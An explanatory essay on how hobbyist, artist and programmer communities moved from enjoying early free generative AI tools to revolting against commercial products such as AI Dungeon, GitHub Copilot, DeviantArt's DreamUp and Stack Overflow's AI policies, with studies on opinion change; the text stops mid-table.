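# Why communities that welcomed early generative AI turned against it

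## What were the early generative tools, and what changed when they became products?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or code after learning patterns from large collections of examples. From about 2015 to the middle of 2022, its users were mostly hobbyists, artists, programmers and researchers, and most of the tools were free. Companies then began to sell much stronger versions. Many of the communities that had enjoyed the early tools later banned, boycotted or campaigned against the new ones, while other people, including some from the same communities, became committed supporters.

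Observers variously attribute the change to fear of losing work, ethical objections to how companies built the systems, the volume of AI-generated material, news coverage, and distaste for particular companies and public figures. Each explanation points to something that changed in 2022 and 2023, so weighing them requires knowing fairly exactly what tools people had before, what they got afterwards, and when.

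### How a generative model learns

The model at the centre of any such tool is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Before training, the numbers are random and the output is rubbish. A training program then goes through a collection of existing works, the training data, which developers have often copied from the open web without asking the people who made them. The program hides part of each example, has the model predict the hidden part, compares the prediction with the original, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the prediction more accurate. In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described the same gradual adjustment, over millions of examples, for a network that sorts photographs into categories. They added that they understood surprisingly little about why some models worked and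 others failed.

In a text model, the hidden part is the next word. *2019*, a history of one early game from 50 Years of Text Games, gives the example of a sentence that begins "Would you prefer chicken or". The model will probably finish it with "beef?" or "fish?", because similar sentences in the training text ended that way. The user's opening text is the prompt. The model adds a word, then uses the longer text as a new prompt and adds another. It answers a question the same way, by adding words that are likely to follow it.

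For pictures, the leading method around 2018 was the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Zucconi explains in a primer on AI art. One network makes images, a second learns to tell them from real ones, and training against each other improves both. GANs could produce very convincing faces, but users could not simply ask for a person with red hair.

That changed with CLIP, a model released in January 2021 by OpenAI, then best known as a research laboratory. CLIP scores how well a caption fits a picture. According to ML Berkeley's *Alien Dreams*, a first-hand account of the art scene that followed, hackers and artists realized within a day that they could steer an image generator by repeatedly altering a picture to raise its score against a text prompt. DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, the stronger systems of 2022, rely on diffusion instead. Developers add visual noise to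 the training images and train the model to remove it. The finished model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture is left.

### Free, strange and not very good

DeepDream, the first of these tools to reach a wide public, came out of an attempt to see what an image-recognition network had learned. Mordvintsev and colleagues fed a photograph to the network, picked one of its layers, and altered the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer had detected. Repeating this made a cloud that looked slightly like a bird look more and more like one, until the sky held a detailed bird. They had trained the network mostly on animals, so the sky also filled with creatures they labelled "Pig-Snail" and "Dog-Fish". They ended their post of June 2015 by wondering whether neural networks might become a tool for artists. Two weeks later, in *DeepDream*, Mordvintsev,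 Olah and Tyka (2015) put the code online as a notebook, a document that mixes explanation with runnable code. They noted interest from "programmers and artists alike".

GANs reached the public partly through the art market, where Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for over $400,000 in 2018, and partly through Ganbreeder, a website that artist and tool designer Joel Simon opened that November. Visitors picked the most interesting of several pictures, and the site "bred" new variations from it. According to Science Friday's *These Stunning Images Were Created Using The Forces Behind Evolution*, Simon wanted to find out whether such a system could evolve art. The site later became Artbreeder. In August 2021 its home page, Artbreeder's *Extend your imagination*, listed about 160 million images and carried admiring posts from 2019, several of them from people who design characters and creatures.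 One wrote, "finally AI that i can truly use in the creative process!" Because the company chose these testimonials, they don't show how common the feeling was, but some concept artists were publicly praising a generative tool three years before many in their trade began to campaign against such tools.

People enjoyed early text generators in a similar way. Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University in Utah, released the game AI Dungeon in April 2019. It ran on OpenAI's text model GPT-2 and was barely coherent. One early list of options included attacking with a slice of bread. A version using the full-sized GPT-2 followed at the end of the year and let players type any action they liked. It had 100,000 players within a week and over a million by February 2020. 50 Years of Text Games recalls that people at the time mostly shared AI output to laugh at how bad it was, but AI Dungeon's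 output was sometimes good. AI Weirdness (2019), the blog of the scientist Janelle Shane, had already called a rival GPT-2 game "SO WEIRD and SO FUN".

AI Dungeon wasn't making anyone rich. Each new session moved five gigabytes of data, which cost 30 to 40 cents, and the university lab hosting the game ran up a $50,000 bill in three days. Fans helped Walton move the files to a peer-to-peer network.

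After the release of CLIP, free notebooks brought the same spirit to pictures. Hertzmann (2021), in *The Life-Cycle of AI Art Techniques*, described artists and technologists collaborating worldwide through Twitter and the code-sharing site GitHub, at a pace he thought unprecedented. The best-known method combined CLIP with an image generator called VQGAN. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues reported in *VQGAN-CLIP* that most people who built on it worked in notebooks, many did not think of themselves as programmers, and they saw the results as art they had made together with the software. Some stopped the program halfway, painted over the image and started it again. The researchers say they based these observations on casual conversations and on watching people work, but the observations match the ML Berkeley account, whose writer felt "like an artist" and loved the pictures for looking as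 if an alien had made them.

The last and most popular of these free toys was DALL·E mini, which Boris Dayma, a machine learning engineer in Texas, built in July 2021 for a competition run by Google and the AI company Hugging Face. It imitated OpenAI's DALL·E, which outsiders could not use. Rao (2022) interviewed Dayma for *How the author of DALL-E Mini created the ultimate meme maker*. His own most creative test had been the Eiffel Tower on the moon, and he learned from the public that the program could make jokes, such as Yoda robbing a liquor store or an octopus assembling Ikea furniture. Its images of celebrities were crude but recognisable. DALL·E mini went viral in early June 2022, when it was making around 50,000 images a day, according to the newsletter item *Text-to-Image Goes Viral*.

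Complaints about copying and the first signs of AI replacing human work appeared before 2022, on a small scale. Artnome, a blog on digital art, recounts how Ganbreeder users turned on an artist named Reben in 2019 for using pictures they had bred. He answered that he had thought the algorithm produced them at random. Walton had trained AI Dungeon on stories from ChooseYourStory, a site for interactive fiction, and some of its writers were upset to discover the copied text in a public GitHub account. They later noticed their characters' names in the game. Walton's company sold subscriptions, and in 2020 it put the stronger GPT-3 behind a paywall. *VQGAN-CLIP* (2022) lists over a dozen commercial apps built on the method, with more than 10 million uses among them. Dayma told MPR News' *When machine learning meets surrealist art meets Reddit, you get DALL-E mini* (2022) that small businesses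 without the budget for a designer were using his program for graphics.

Most of the evidence for the early welcome comes from enthusiasts, who write more than people who are indifferent. Later research does little to correct for this. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covers 122,506 posts from 80 creative subreddits, the user-run forums on Reddit, but its data start in April 2022, when DALL·E 2 was announced, so it can't show how these communities received earlier tools.

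### The releases of 2022 and 2023

OpenAI first gave DALL·E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other chosen users in the spring of 2022, then to 1,000 more people a week. *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) announced the commercial launch on 20 July, though OpenAI's later *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) dates the beta to June. The company set prices, began inviting a million people from its waiting list, and gave users the right to sell what they made. It said users planned to make illustrations for children's books, concept art and characters for games, and storyboards for films. In 2019 some concept artists had been using Artbreeder as a source for their own work, but now a company was advertising finished concept art as something its customers could produce.

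Midjourney, a small independent lab, opened to everyone about a week later. Vice's *Inside Midjourney, The Generative Art AI That Rivals DALL-E* compared its fantasy scenes with rendered concept art from a video game and noted that the company had published nothing about its training data. Midjourney sold to companies from the start. The Decoder's *Midjourney* describes a corporate plan required for work done for companies with over $1 million in annual sales.

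Stable Diffusion followed in August, and it differed from the other two because anyone could download it. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* promised pictures in a few seconds on an ordinary gaming graphics card. The company's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* boasted of a single file that "compresses the visual information of humanity into a few gigabytes". People whose pictures had gone into the file were likely to see this less favorably.

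On 30 November, OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a free research preview. Its developers had taken an existing text model and trained it towards the answers that people ranked highest. Two months later, the company added a subscription and said that it was exploring business plans (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Plus*, 2023). By then it was also selling developers access to its image model, which they could build into their own apps (OpenAI, *DALL·E API now available in public beta*, 2022). Microsoft (2023) went further, putting one assistant on the Windows taskbar and selling employers another, priced per user, inside Word, Excel and Outlook.

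| Date | Release | Terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | DeepDream code | Free notebook | Mordvintsev and colleagues |
| November 2018 | Ganbreeder, later Artbreeder | Public website | Science Friday |
| 2019 | AI Dungeon | Free at first; paid tier with GPT-3 from June 2020 | 50 Years of Text Games |
| January 2021 | CLIP | Free download, then free notebooks | ML Berkeley |
| June 2022 | DALL·E mini goes viral | Free website | *Text-to-Image Goes Viral* |
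| 20 July 2022 | DALL·E 2 beta | Some free credits, then $15 for about 460 images | OpenAI |
| Late July 2022 | Midjourney open beta | 25 free prompts, then $10 or $30 a month | The Decoder |
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Free download, commercial use allowed | Stability AI |
| 3 November 2022 | DALL·E for app developers | Public beta | OpenAI |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Free preview | OpenAI |
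| 1 February 2023 | ChatGPT Plus | $20 a month | OpenAI |
| 26 September 2023 | Copilot in Windows | No extra charge | Microsoft |
| 1 November 2023 | Copilot for Microsoft 365 | $30 per user per month | Microsoft |

### Quality, price, scale and profit

Commercialisation here means this move from free experiments to paid products, built into platforms and sold to employers. It changed at least four things in little more than a year, and each of the usual explanations for the backlash relies on one or two of them.

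The most obvious change was in quality. The pictures people made with CLIP in 2021 were charming because they looked odd. A year later, image generators could produce pictures that a journalist might mistake for professional game art, and ChatGPT could write fluent paragraphs on request.

Stable Diffusion cost nothing, ChatGPT kept a free version, and AI Dungeon had charged some players since 2020, so paywalls don't easily explain the backlash. But the new price lists gave each picture a price, a little over three cents at OpenAI's rates, that a client could compare with an illustrator's fee.

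The commercial products made far more images than the early tools had. DALL·E mini made around 50,000 images a day at its most popular. DALL·E 2 was making over 2 million a day by late September 2022 and over 4 million by early November. Stability AI's 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million a day, or about 170 each. The number of users also jumped with ChatGPT, which analysts at the bank UBS estimated had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Microsoft's taskbar button then reached people who had never looked for such a tool, whereas nearly all early adopters (people who used generative tools before the commercial releases of 2022) had sought one out.

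The tools also became a large business. The early ones had cost a university laboratory $50,000 and won Dayma a reputation. By 2024 Midjourney was reportedly taking in $300 million, according to Pillay (2025) in *TIME*. OpenAI had begun in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to share its work, but by 2022 it had a for-profit arm and a billion-dollar deal with Microsoft. Some of the hobbyists took jobs in the industry that others from the same scene came to oppose. Katherine Crowson, who had the idea of joining VQGAN to CLIP, was Stability AI's lead generative AI developer by August 2022.

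These changes came so close together that their timing alone cannot show which of them mattered. But cheap, capable image generators began competing with illustrators in July and August 2022, while most writers first encountered comparable text generators at the end of November. If illustrators turned hostile first and writers some months later, that would be evidence for explanations tied to a particular craft and against a general souring on AI.

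### Terms for a change of opinion

"The community turned against AI" can describe several different events, and social scientists have separate words for them.

Issue polarisation means that opinions on a question move apart into two opposed groups. For example, a forum has polarised if most people had mild views on AI pictures and, a year later, half want them banned and half want them everywhere. If nearly everyone moves in the same direction, opinion has shifted without polarising.

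Affective polarisation is dislike of the people on the other side, as distinct from disagreement with their views. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes et al., 2019) applies the term to Democrats and Republicans, who increasingly regard each other as hypocritical and closed-minded and avoid each other's company. People who disagree completely about AI art can like each other more than people who disagree only about the details.

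A group's average opinion can change by conversion, when members change their minds, or through a composition effect, when different people join or leave. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members and 600 of them like AI art. If 300 of those 600 stop liking it, support falls from 60 to 30 per cent by conversion. If nobody changes their mind but 1,000 people who dislike AI art join, support also falls to 30 per cent, by composition. Researchers can tell the two cases apart with a panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly. A repeated cross-section questions a new sample each time, so it would show the same fall in both.

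## What happened in communities that had welcomed the tools?

Nobody ran a panel study in the communities where early generative tools were popular. The evidence is what members posted, voted on, cancelled and deleted, and what reporters wrote at the time. It shows fairly clearly when a quarrel broke out and what the angriest people were angry about, but it is much harder to tell how many others agreed.

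People may also misremember how the tools were first received. Someone who now dislikes generative AI may remember having always distrusted it, and someone who misses the old tools may remember them as more popular than they were. Posts and reviews written before each dispute are therefore better evidence than later recollections.

### AI Dungeon and the private stories

The first revolt came in April 2021, more than a year before the commercial releases of 2022, among people who loved AI Dungeon. When the version with the full-sized GPT-2 appeared in December 2019, Janelle Shane told her Twitter followers "You MUST play AI Dungeon 2" and suggested eating the moon in the game, in a post that mxdwn reproduced. PC Gamer's *This AI writes a text adventure while you play it* called the game "intense" when it worked, but said it sometimes got stuck in a loop or crashed.

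The enthusiasm lasted. Even during the dispute, a veteran player quoted in Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) called the improvement in storytelling after GPT-3 arrived in July 2020 "heavenly". The game's rating in Google's app store had been as high as 4.8, according to Utah Business.

Players liked the game largely because they could write anything and keep their stories private unless they chose to share them. Many wrote erotica. One player found a security flaw that exposed every story in the game and downloaded several hundred thousand of them. The player checked a sample of 188,000 and found sexually explicit words in 31 per cent.

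Some of the stories depicted the sexual abuse of children. OpenAI told Wired that its new monitoring system had discovered them. Latitude, the company Nick Walton had founded to run the game, said instead in a 2023 apology, *OpenAI and Filters*, that it had noticed such stories among those that players published and had approached OpenAI itself. Either way, OpenAI wanted quick action. Latitude could write its own filter in a hurry or adopt OpenAI's, which barred sex and the kind of fantasy violence common in adventure games. It wrote its own and switched it on in late April without telling the players.

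The filter worked badly, flagging even the phrase "8-year-old laptop". It flagged one player's story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after a swear word, and it stopped the same player, playing a mother in another story, from hugging the children goodbye. Latitude also announced that staff would read flagged stories and might read a player's other stories if the flag looked correct. In an interview for Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, a player who had used the game to work through an experience of childhood sexual abuse compared the change to finding "a hidden camera in the bedroom all along".

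Players cancelled subscriptions, or said they had, and posted bad reviews to drive down the game's store rating, which fell to 2.6 within about three weeks. The volunteers who ran an unofficial chat server closed it temporarily so they could sleep. NovelAI, a planned competitor, gained over 6,000 members on its new chat server in a few days, before it had released even a test version.

NovelAI was another AI story writer, which its developers were building on GPT-Neo, an open-source model that OpenAI did not control. People who had turned against machine-written fiction would probably not have queued for it, so this is a clear case of users rejecting the owner but keeping the technology. Few of them defended the content that the filter targeted. One player wrote that almost everyone might accept a ban on that content, but that the company could go on extending its rules arbitrarily.

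In late May, Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on the message board 4chan. According to Latitude's *AI Dungeon Guidebook*, the poster was a contractor who labelled data for OpenAI, and Latitude had not known that the contractor had the stories. Latitude stopped its staff from reading private stories in August 2021 and later changed its main AI supplier. It now promises in *Playing AI Dungeon* that nobody moderates unpublished single-player stories. In the 2023 apology, the company also conceded that its training data and OpenAI's model had contained unsafe material. As a result, it had banned some players for passages the software wrote.

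### DALL·E mini and the jokes of June 2022

The meme-makers around DALL·E mini never revolted. Input reported that Weird Dall-E Generations, a Twitter account that collected the program's oddest pictures, had nearly 638,000 followers in June 2022. Ernie Smith, who ran a smaller account that fed news headlines into the program, told Input that it was "a new form of imagination". Smith, a former graphic designer, was less sure in Tedium's *Absurd Images From Thin Air*, written the same month, and said there that a designer "would love this tool and hate it all the same".

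James Betker, who had written a free program that imitated voices, was losing enthusiasm for it before the big commercial launches. He told MPR News that he no longer felt like developing it, because people could use it to fake a politician's speech or evidence for a court.

By December, Know Your Meme's *The Year Of AI Generators* (2022) was looking back on the "carefree days of June", when people had heard of image generators but had not yet fully grasped the threat to artists. It described Stable Diffusion, DALL·E and Midjourney as "trained on the hard work of thousands of real artists", then cheerfully picked its favourite memes made with them. Many other people must also have come to object to the tools on moral grounds while still enjoying them.

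A "Weird Dall-E" community on Reddit was still sharing pictures in July 2024, according to Know Your Meme's *20 Surreal And Dreamlike Images From The Twisted Mind Of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). By then some people had begun to miss the style of early AI pictures. In *AI Imagery Isn't What It Used to Be*, Frankel (2026) quoted a post claiming that "Image generation was better when it was worse" and largely agreed, finding recent AI pictures smoother and duller.

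Frankel also wrote that the public had met the first well-known generators with "fear and distrust", and doubted that anyone had looked at DALL·E's pictures in 2022 and thought their job was finished. Press coverage from June 2022, less than four years before the essay, fits this poorly, because it shows most people laughing and a former designer already uneasy.

### GitHub Copilot, from preview to product

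GitHub is a website, owned by Microsoft, where programmers store and share code. In the summer of 2021 it released a preview of Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, from single lines to whole functions. Copilot was trained on code from public projects.

Free-software organisations were cool towards GitHub Copilot from the start. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for software that anyone may study, change and share, called it "unacceptable and unjust" in 2021, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Another Open Source Group Blasts GitHub Copilot, Advocates Leaving GitHub* (2022). But the Software Freedom Conservancy, which provides legal and practical services to free and open-source projects, put up with the preview for a year. *Give Up GitHub* (Kühn and Gingerich, 2022), written by two of its staff, gives a month-by-month account of how its patience ended.

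In July 2021 the Conservancy raised its concerns in a video call, and the companies promised to "answer soon". After six months without an answer, Kühn published the questions. Three weeks later the Conservancy set up a committee of experts and a public discussion, but GitHub ignored its invitation. In June 2022 GitHub replied that it would not join a discussion, because that seemed unlikely to change the Conservancy's position. That month it also began charging for Copilot.

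The Conservancy had three questions:

1. What case law supported the claim by GitHub's then chief executive that training on public code is fair use and that the output belongs to the user?
2. If a company may train on any code, why had Microsoft left out the code of Windows and Office?
3. Which projects, under which licences, were in the training data?

Many open-source projects use a "copyleft" licence, which lets anyone reuse the code if they share the result on the same terms. If a model can absorb such code and produce unlicensed suggestions, the people who shared their code lose that protection, while those who kept theirs private are unaffected. In *Why is Copilot so bad?*, the programmer LtWorf (2022) wrote that if copyright did not exist and all code were public, "we'd all be very glad that copilot was there". Under LWN's *Software Freedom Conservancy* (2022), one commenter argued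 that a model that had learned the structure of code had no reason to copy whole blocks of it, and another answered that nobody outside Microsoft really knew how Copilot worked.

On 30 June the Conservancy stopped using GitHub and called on all open-source developers to leave. It did not force its existing member projects to move, but it would accept new ones only if they had a long-term plan to leave. WP Tavern's *Software Freedom Conservancy Calls for GitHub Boycott* described the paid launch as the final straw, which agrees with Kühn and Gingerich's explanation. They wrote that they had given the matter low priority because Copilot seemed "more research prototype than product" for its first year.

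This is unusually direct evidence that commercialisation can trigger a revolt, since the product's critics named the sale as what had changed. The evidence is slightly weaker because GitHub refused to talk at almost the same time, and because it comes from a campaigning organisation. Kühn and Gingerich gave no figures for how many developers followed them, and they expected leaving to take a long time and considerable sacrifice. Some programmers sued over the training data instead.

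The Conservancy did not object to coding assistants in principle. Its committee had provisionally concluded that developers could build one that respected open-source licences by default. Kühn and Gingerich also compared GitHub unfavourably with Amazon, whose new assistant reportedly gave licence information with its suggestions, though they had not examined that assistant closely.

Some programmers did come to reject the technology itself. Willison (2026) collected the posts of Chad Whitacre, who had spent years trying to find ways to pay open-source developers. Whitacre tried Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, on a side project. He worked with it for more than twelve hours a day for three days and felt "intoxicated". After a long weekend away from the computer, the experience seemed more like having another person in his head, owned by "a budding megacorp". By the end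 of May 2026 he had announced that he was leaving technology, including open source, to live offline. This is only one case, but it is well documented, and Whitacre had plainly enjoyed the tool. Even in this case, part of the complaint was about the company that owned the tool.

### DeviantArt and DreamUp

DeviantArt, where artists have shown their work since the early 2000s, had a community that was fond of the site. Its users had never come to hate it the way people hate Twitter or Facebook, according to *'I feel betrayed'* (Waite, 2022). How they felt about AI pictures is less clear. Midjourney images were already very common there before November 2022, according to Engadget's *DeviantArt is launching its own AI art generator*, and *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) found that most of the site's artists had voiced no concern until then.

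That could mean they approved, or just as easily that they hadn't thought much about it. Artists elsewhere had thought about it, and the animation site Newgrounds and the art sites Inkblot and Fur Affinity had banned AI pictures some weeks earlier, according to Vice's *Sci-Fi Reddit Community Bans AI-Art for Being 'Low Effort' Posting*.

On 11 November 2022 DeviantArt launched DreamUp, a generator built on Stable Diffusion, which gave users a few free images and charged for more. The same day, it introduced "noai", a label in a page's code meaning that outside companies should not train models on the page's image. DeviantArt presented the label as a protection but left it off by default. Kotaku (2022) reported that artists had to opt out each image by hand. They also had to apply, and wait for a review, to stop DreamUp's users from putting their names in prompts.

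Many artists concluded that DeviantArt had trained DreamUp on their work. The company denied this in *Create AI-Generated Art Fairly with DreamUp*. Others had trained Stable Diffusion on pictures from across the web, including DeviantArt, without the company's agreement. But DeviantArt then built DreamUp, a paid service, on that model and, for about a day, marked its members' work as available for future training.

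Members protested at once, and DeviantArt immediately conceded by putting the "noai" label on every work. This did little to reassure them. The illustrator Megan Ruiz told Waite that the label was only a declaration and stopped nobody from using the pictures. *Lessons from DeviantArt's AI Debacle* (Plagiarism Today, 2022) pointed out that Stable Diffusion could not unlearn what it had learned. "Pete", a freelance artist who did not want his real name published, deleted his account, which held a record of his work going back to his teens.

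Lin's study gives a rare measurement of what a protest like this amounted to. It compares 4,388 digital artists with 559 makers of jewellery, dolls, woodwork and other crafts. All of them had had work featured on the site before 2021, and none of them labelled any of their work as AI-made. Image generators compete with a digital painter much more directly than with a woodcarver, so the craft makers give an idea of how many works the digital artists would have posted without DreamUp. For each artist in each month from January 2021 to December 2023, the model is

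expected number of works = exp(β × *after DreamUp* × *digital artist* + artist effect + month effect)

The artist effect accounts for some people always posting more than others, and the month effect for changes that hit everyone. The two terms in italics are 1 when true and 0 when false, so β measures only the extra change among digital artists after the launch. Lin estimated it at −0.24. Since e^−0.24 is about 0.79, digital artists posted roughly 21 per cent fewer works than expected. A simpler linear version gave 12 per cent, and its estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

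Lin then looked at 1,467 of these artists who also used Instagram. They posted about 24 per cent fewer works on DeviantArt, but the number they posted on Instagram did not measurably change. They were still making art and showing it in public, so they had withdrawn specifically from DeviantArt. Lin attributes this mainly to worry about copying, but allows that it may also express frustration.

Frustration seems to deserve more weight, since anyone can copy a picture from Instagram too. The study misses artists who deleted their accounts before Lin collected the data, so the true fall was probably larger.

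About 11 per cent of the artists in Lin's full sample adopted AI. Adopters who were already on the site then posted 55 to 60 per cent more works than before. Lin also cites research by Huang, Fu and Ghose on another art platform, LOFTER, where artists posted 40 to 50 per cent less after the site added an image generator. They did not go back to their old rate when the site removed it.

DeviantArt kept DreamUp. Tubefilter's *deviantART says artists made $23 million on its platform last year* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Moti Levy, wrote in January 2026 that the company had been "100% right", that there had been no mass exodus, and that it was approaching 110 million registered users. Lin's data partly support him, because digital artists were no more likely than craft makers to stop posting altogether. But registered users include dormant accounts and bots, and Aftermath's *DeviantArt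 In 2024 Sure Sounds Like A Shithole* (2024), summarising an investigation by Slate, described a site infested with bots and scams.

DeviantArt's troubles began before AI. Engagement fell by about 43 per cent between 2013 and 2019. The 22 visual artists interviewed for *The Enshittification of the Creative Internet* said that online art spaces had declined as the platforms grew, so some of the anger of November 2022 probably predated DreamUp.

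The critics Waite interviewed did not reject the technology outright. Pete thought there were "absolutely uses for AI art", and Ruiz wanted a generator trained on licensed pictures. They objected to how Stability AI and its suppliers had built the model as well as to DeviantArt's conduct, so a change to DeviantArt's settings could not satisfy them.

### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers, where volunteers write, correct and rank the answers. Its members never welcomed AI-generated answers. After ChatGPT appeared, the site temporarily banned them, and the announcement scored +5,249 (upvotes minus downvotes). *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was the highest score ever on the forum where members discuss how the site is run.

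The company overturned the ban in 2023 without consulting the moderators. From June to August many of them went on strike, and 125 signed a letter saying that they would no longer close bad questions or handle user reports. Scholtz and colleagues found that fewer questions were closed during the strike, and a moderator's screenshot showed a growing backlog.

A second quarrel followed, over money. In April 2023 Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, had promised AI models that would "reward the users who contribute". In May 2024 the company announced that it would give OpenAI subscription access to the site's answers, and that ChatGPT would credit them. Members voted the announcement down to a score of −1,065. Some deleted their old answers or replaced them with gibberish, and moderators restored the text. Others changed their usernames to say that they no longer fed AI.

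"We are literally curating Google's data set for free", one member had written about a similar deal with Google. Contributors had published their answers under a licence that requires credit and sharing on the same terms, and they could not see how a model that blends millions of answers would honour it. Another popular comment supported payment if it went to the people who wrote the content. These complaints were about the terms of the sale, whereas in the earlier vote members had wanted machine-written answers off the site whoever profited from them.

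Scholtz and colleagues closely analysed 81 of 328 posts, all by established members, in discussions of four company announcements. People who are content with an announcement rarely comment on it, so the near-total hostility in these posts (98 or 99 per cent negative on credit and payment) cannot be taken as the view of programmers in general. The company's own survey found that most developers wanted AI tools, although many distrusted them. Participation in the site also fell in these years, but ChatGPT can answer many of the same questions, and the study cannot distinguish people who left in anger from those who no longer needed to ask.

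### What set people off

| Community | Trigger | How long members had had access to the technology | What the critics wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon | Faulty filter and staff reading private stories, April 2021 | GPT-3 for nine months | Privacy and a filter that worked |
| GitHub Copilot | Paid launch and refusal to talk, June 2022 | One year | Answers, and respect for licences |
| DeviantArt | Paid generator and training allowed by default, November 2022 | Stable Diffusion for under three months | Consent before training |
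| Stack Overflow | End of the ban on AI answers, 2023 | ChatGPT for about six months | The ban back |
| Stack Overflow | Deal with OpenAI, May 2024 | ChatGPT for about 17 months | Credit, payment and a choice |

Each of these revolts came when the owner of a site or product announced a decision, usually about material the members had made themselves. None directly followed the release of a better model. Fear of more capable models could still have been building up, with the announcements giving unhappy people a time and place to complain. The earlier bans at Newgrounds, Inkblot and Fur Affinity suggest that it was building up among artists, since the owners there had sided with the objectors and nobody had a grievance against them. But this fear doesn't explain the revolt by AI Dungeon's players, who wanted the most capable model they could get.

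### The people who stayed

Stable Diffusion, the model inside DreamUp, also had a devoted following. Fans used it to make strange new versions of familiar memes. Some on 4chan worked together on prompts for pornographic anime pictures, and the Know Your Meme reviewers joked that AI could unite people as well as divide them. Users of Civitai, a site for sharing open image models and the pictures made with them, kept producing work. Marble's *Trending Today, Forgotten Tomorrow* treated that work as ephemeral and linked it to a wider trend of rapid, superficial content.

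The rules of r/StableDiffusion, the main subreddit for these users, reflect their preference for open-source tools and tools they can run on their own computers. Posts must be about such tools, and members may share paid services only during a monthly event. The rules also forbid hateful comments about art or artists, whether or not the art is AI-made, which suggests that the dispute over AI art had reached the forum.

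When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, no company can read their prompts, raise the price or add a filter, so the events that set off the revolt at AI Dungeon could not happen to them. These models were trained on the same data that offended DeviantArt's artists, but their users were mostly untroubled by it. They came to the models to make pictures, so they had less to object to than the artists whose pictures had been used for training.

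Such a forum is also friendly partly because of who is in it. People join a forum about a tool because they like the tool, and those who stop liking it tend to leave without an argument. The forum could therefore have looked as cheerful as before even if many early users of Stable Diffusion had changed their minds.

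## Did early users change their minds, or did new people join the argument?

A fan forum can stay enthusiastic about the tools because members who become less keen on them leave, and a forum can also turn hostile without any of its members changing their minds.

Suppose a forum for AI pictures has 1,000 early users in the spring of 2022, and 80 per cent of them like the tools. The tools then make the news and 9,000 people join, of whom 30 per cent like them. Early users are now a tenth of the members, so the forum's approval is

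(0.1 × 80) + (0.9 × 30) = 8 + 27 = 35 per cent

A community's approval of AI can fall without any early supporter changing their mind. Suppose 800 of 1,000 members approve of AI, and then enough critics join to bring approval down from 80 to 35 per cent. A moderator who polled members before and after would probably announce that the community had turned against AI.

Departures can also hide a change of opinion. Suppose 400 of the 800 fans among the same 1,000 early users turn against the tools, so the forum now has 400 fans and 600 critics. If 500 of the critics then leave in frustration, 400 of the remaining 500 members are fans. A poll would show 80 per cent support, as it did before, even though half of the original fans changed their minds.

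Contented members also post less, so post counts can overstate opposition. If 800 members like the tools and 200 don't, but 5% of the fans and half of the critics write about them, readers will see 40 fans and 100 critics.

The two possibilities need different explanations. If the early fans changed their minds, something must have put off people who already knew and liked the tools, such as a company's decision or a discovery about the training data. If newcomers brought the hostility, we need to explain why people who first encountered generative AI in late 2022 or 2023 disliked it from the start.

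### Few studies follow the same people

Existing players of AI Dungeon fairly clearly changed their minds, though about the company rather than generative AI. Players cancelled subscriptions, which only subscribers could do, and the game's store rating collapsed within about three weeks, too fast for one set of players to replace another. Some of the bad reviews may have come from outsiders.

The hostile Stack Overflow posts that Scholtz and colleagues analysed all came from established members, so newcomers can't have been the source of that anger. But those members had never welcomed machine-written answers, so their hostility wasn't a change of mind. Lin's DeviantArt evidence is more relevant because the sample contained only artists whose work the site had featured before 2021. The fall of about 21 per cent in their posting was therefore a change in the same people's behaviour, though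 Lin had no record of what they had thought of AI beforehand.

One study did try to track opinion account by account. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) took users who had mentioned a generative tool and collected their tweets with the hashtags #AI and #ArtificialIntelligence from the 60 days before and after the first mention. It then fitted this line to the daily figures:

V = α₀ + β₀d + αi + βid + ε

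Here *d* is the number of days since the user's first mention, and *i* is 1 after that day and 0 before it. *V* is either the number of users tweeting about AI that day or the average sentiment of their tweets. α measures a sudden jump at the first mention, β measures any change in the trend afterwards, and ε is the error term. The number of users tweeting about AI jumped and then declined slightly.

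Following accounts doesn't fully solve the problem here. More people tweeted about AI after the first mention than before it, so the average sentiments before and after come partly from different people. Sixty days is also too short to detect a decline that took a year. The baselines are more useful. Illustrators had a baseline sentiment towards AI of 0.179, against an average of 0.356 for other occupations, a gap larger than the standard deviation among those occupations (0.128). This looks more like a group that was unenthusiastic when it joined the conversation than one that had lost its enthusiasm.

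Posts on Reddit, Twitter and DeviantArt are dated, so a researcher could find accounts that posted happily about CLIP notebooks or Artbreeder in 2021 and read what they posted in 2023. This would miss people who had deleted their accounts in anger, but it would still be far better evidence than a count of posts. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

### Seventeen painters who warmed to AI

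The best panel study of artists comes from China. For *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) recruited 17 digital painters through social media in 2021. Eleven were professionals in game studios, publishing houses or design firms, and six were hobbyists. Every year until 2025, the painters rated 12 statements from 0 to 10 and gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes.

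| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painters taking part | 17 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Positive overall about AI in creative work | 2.18 | 1.20 | 5.07 | 8.07 | 7.57 |
| Copyright and authorship of AI works need clarifying | 7.82 | 8.40 | 9.07 | 9.57 | 9.57 |

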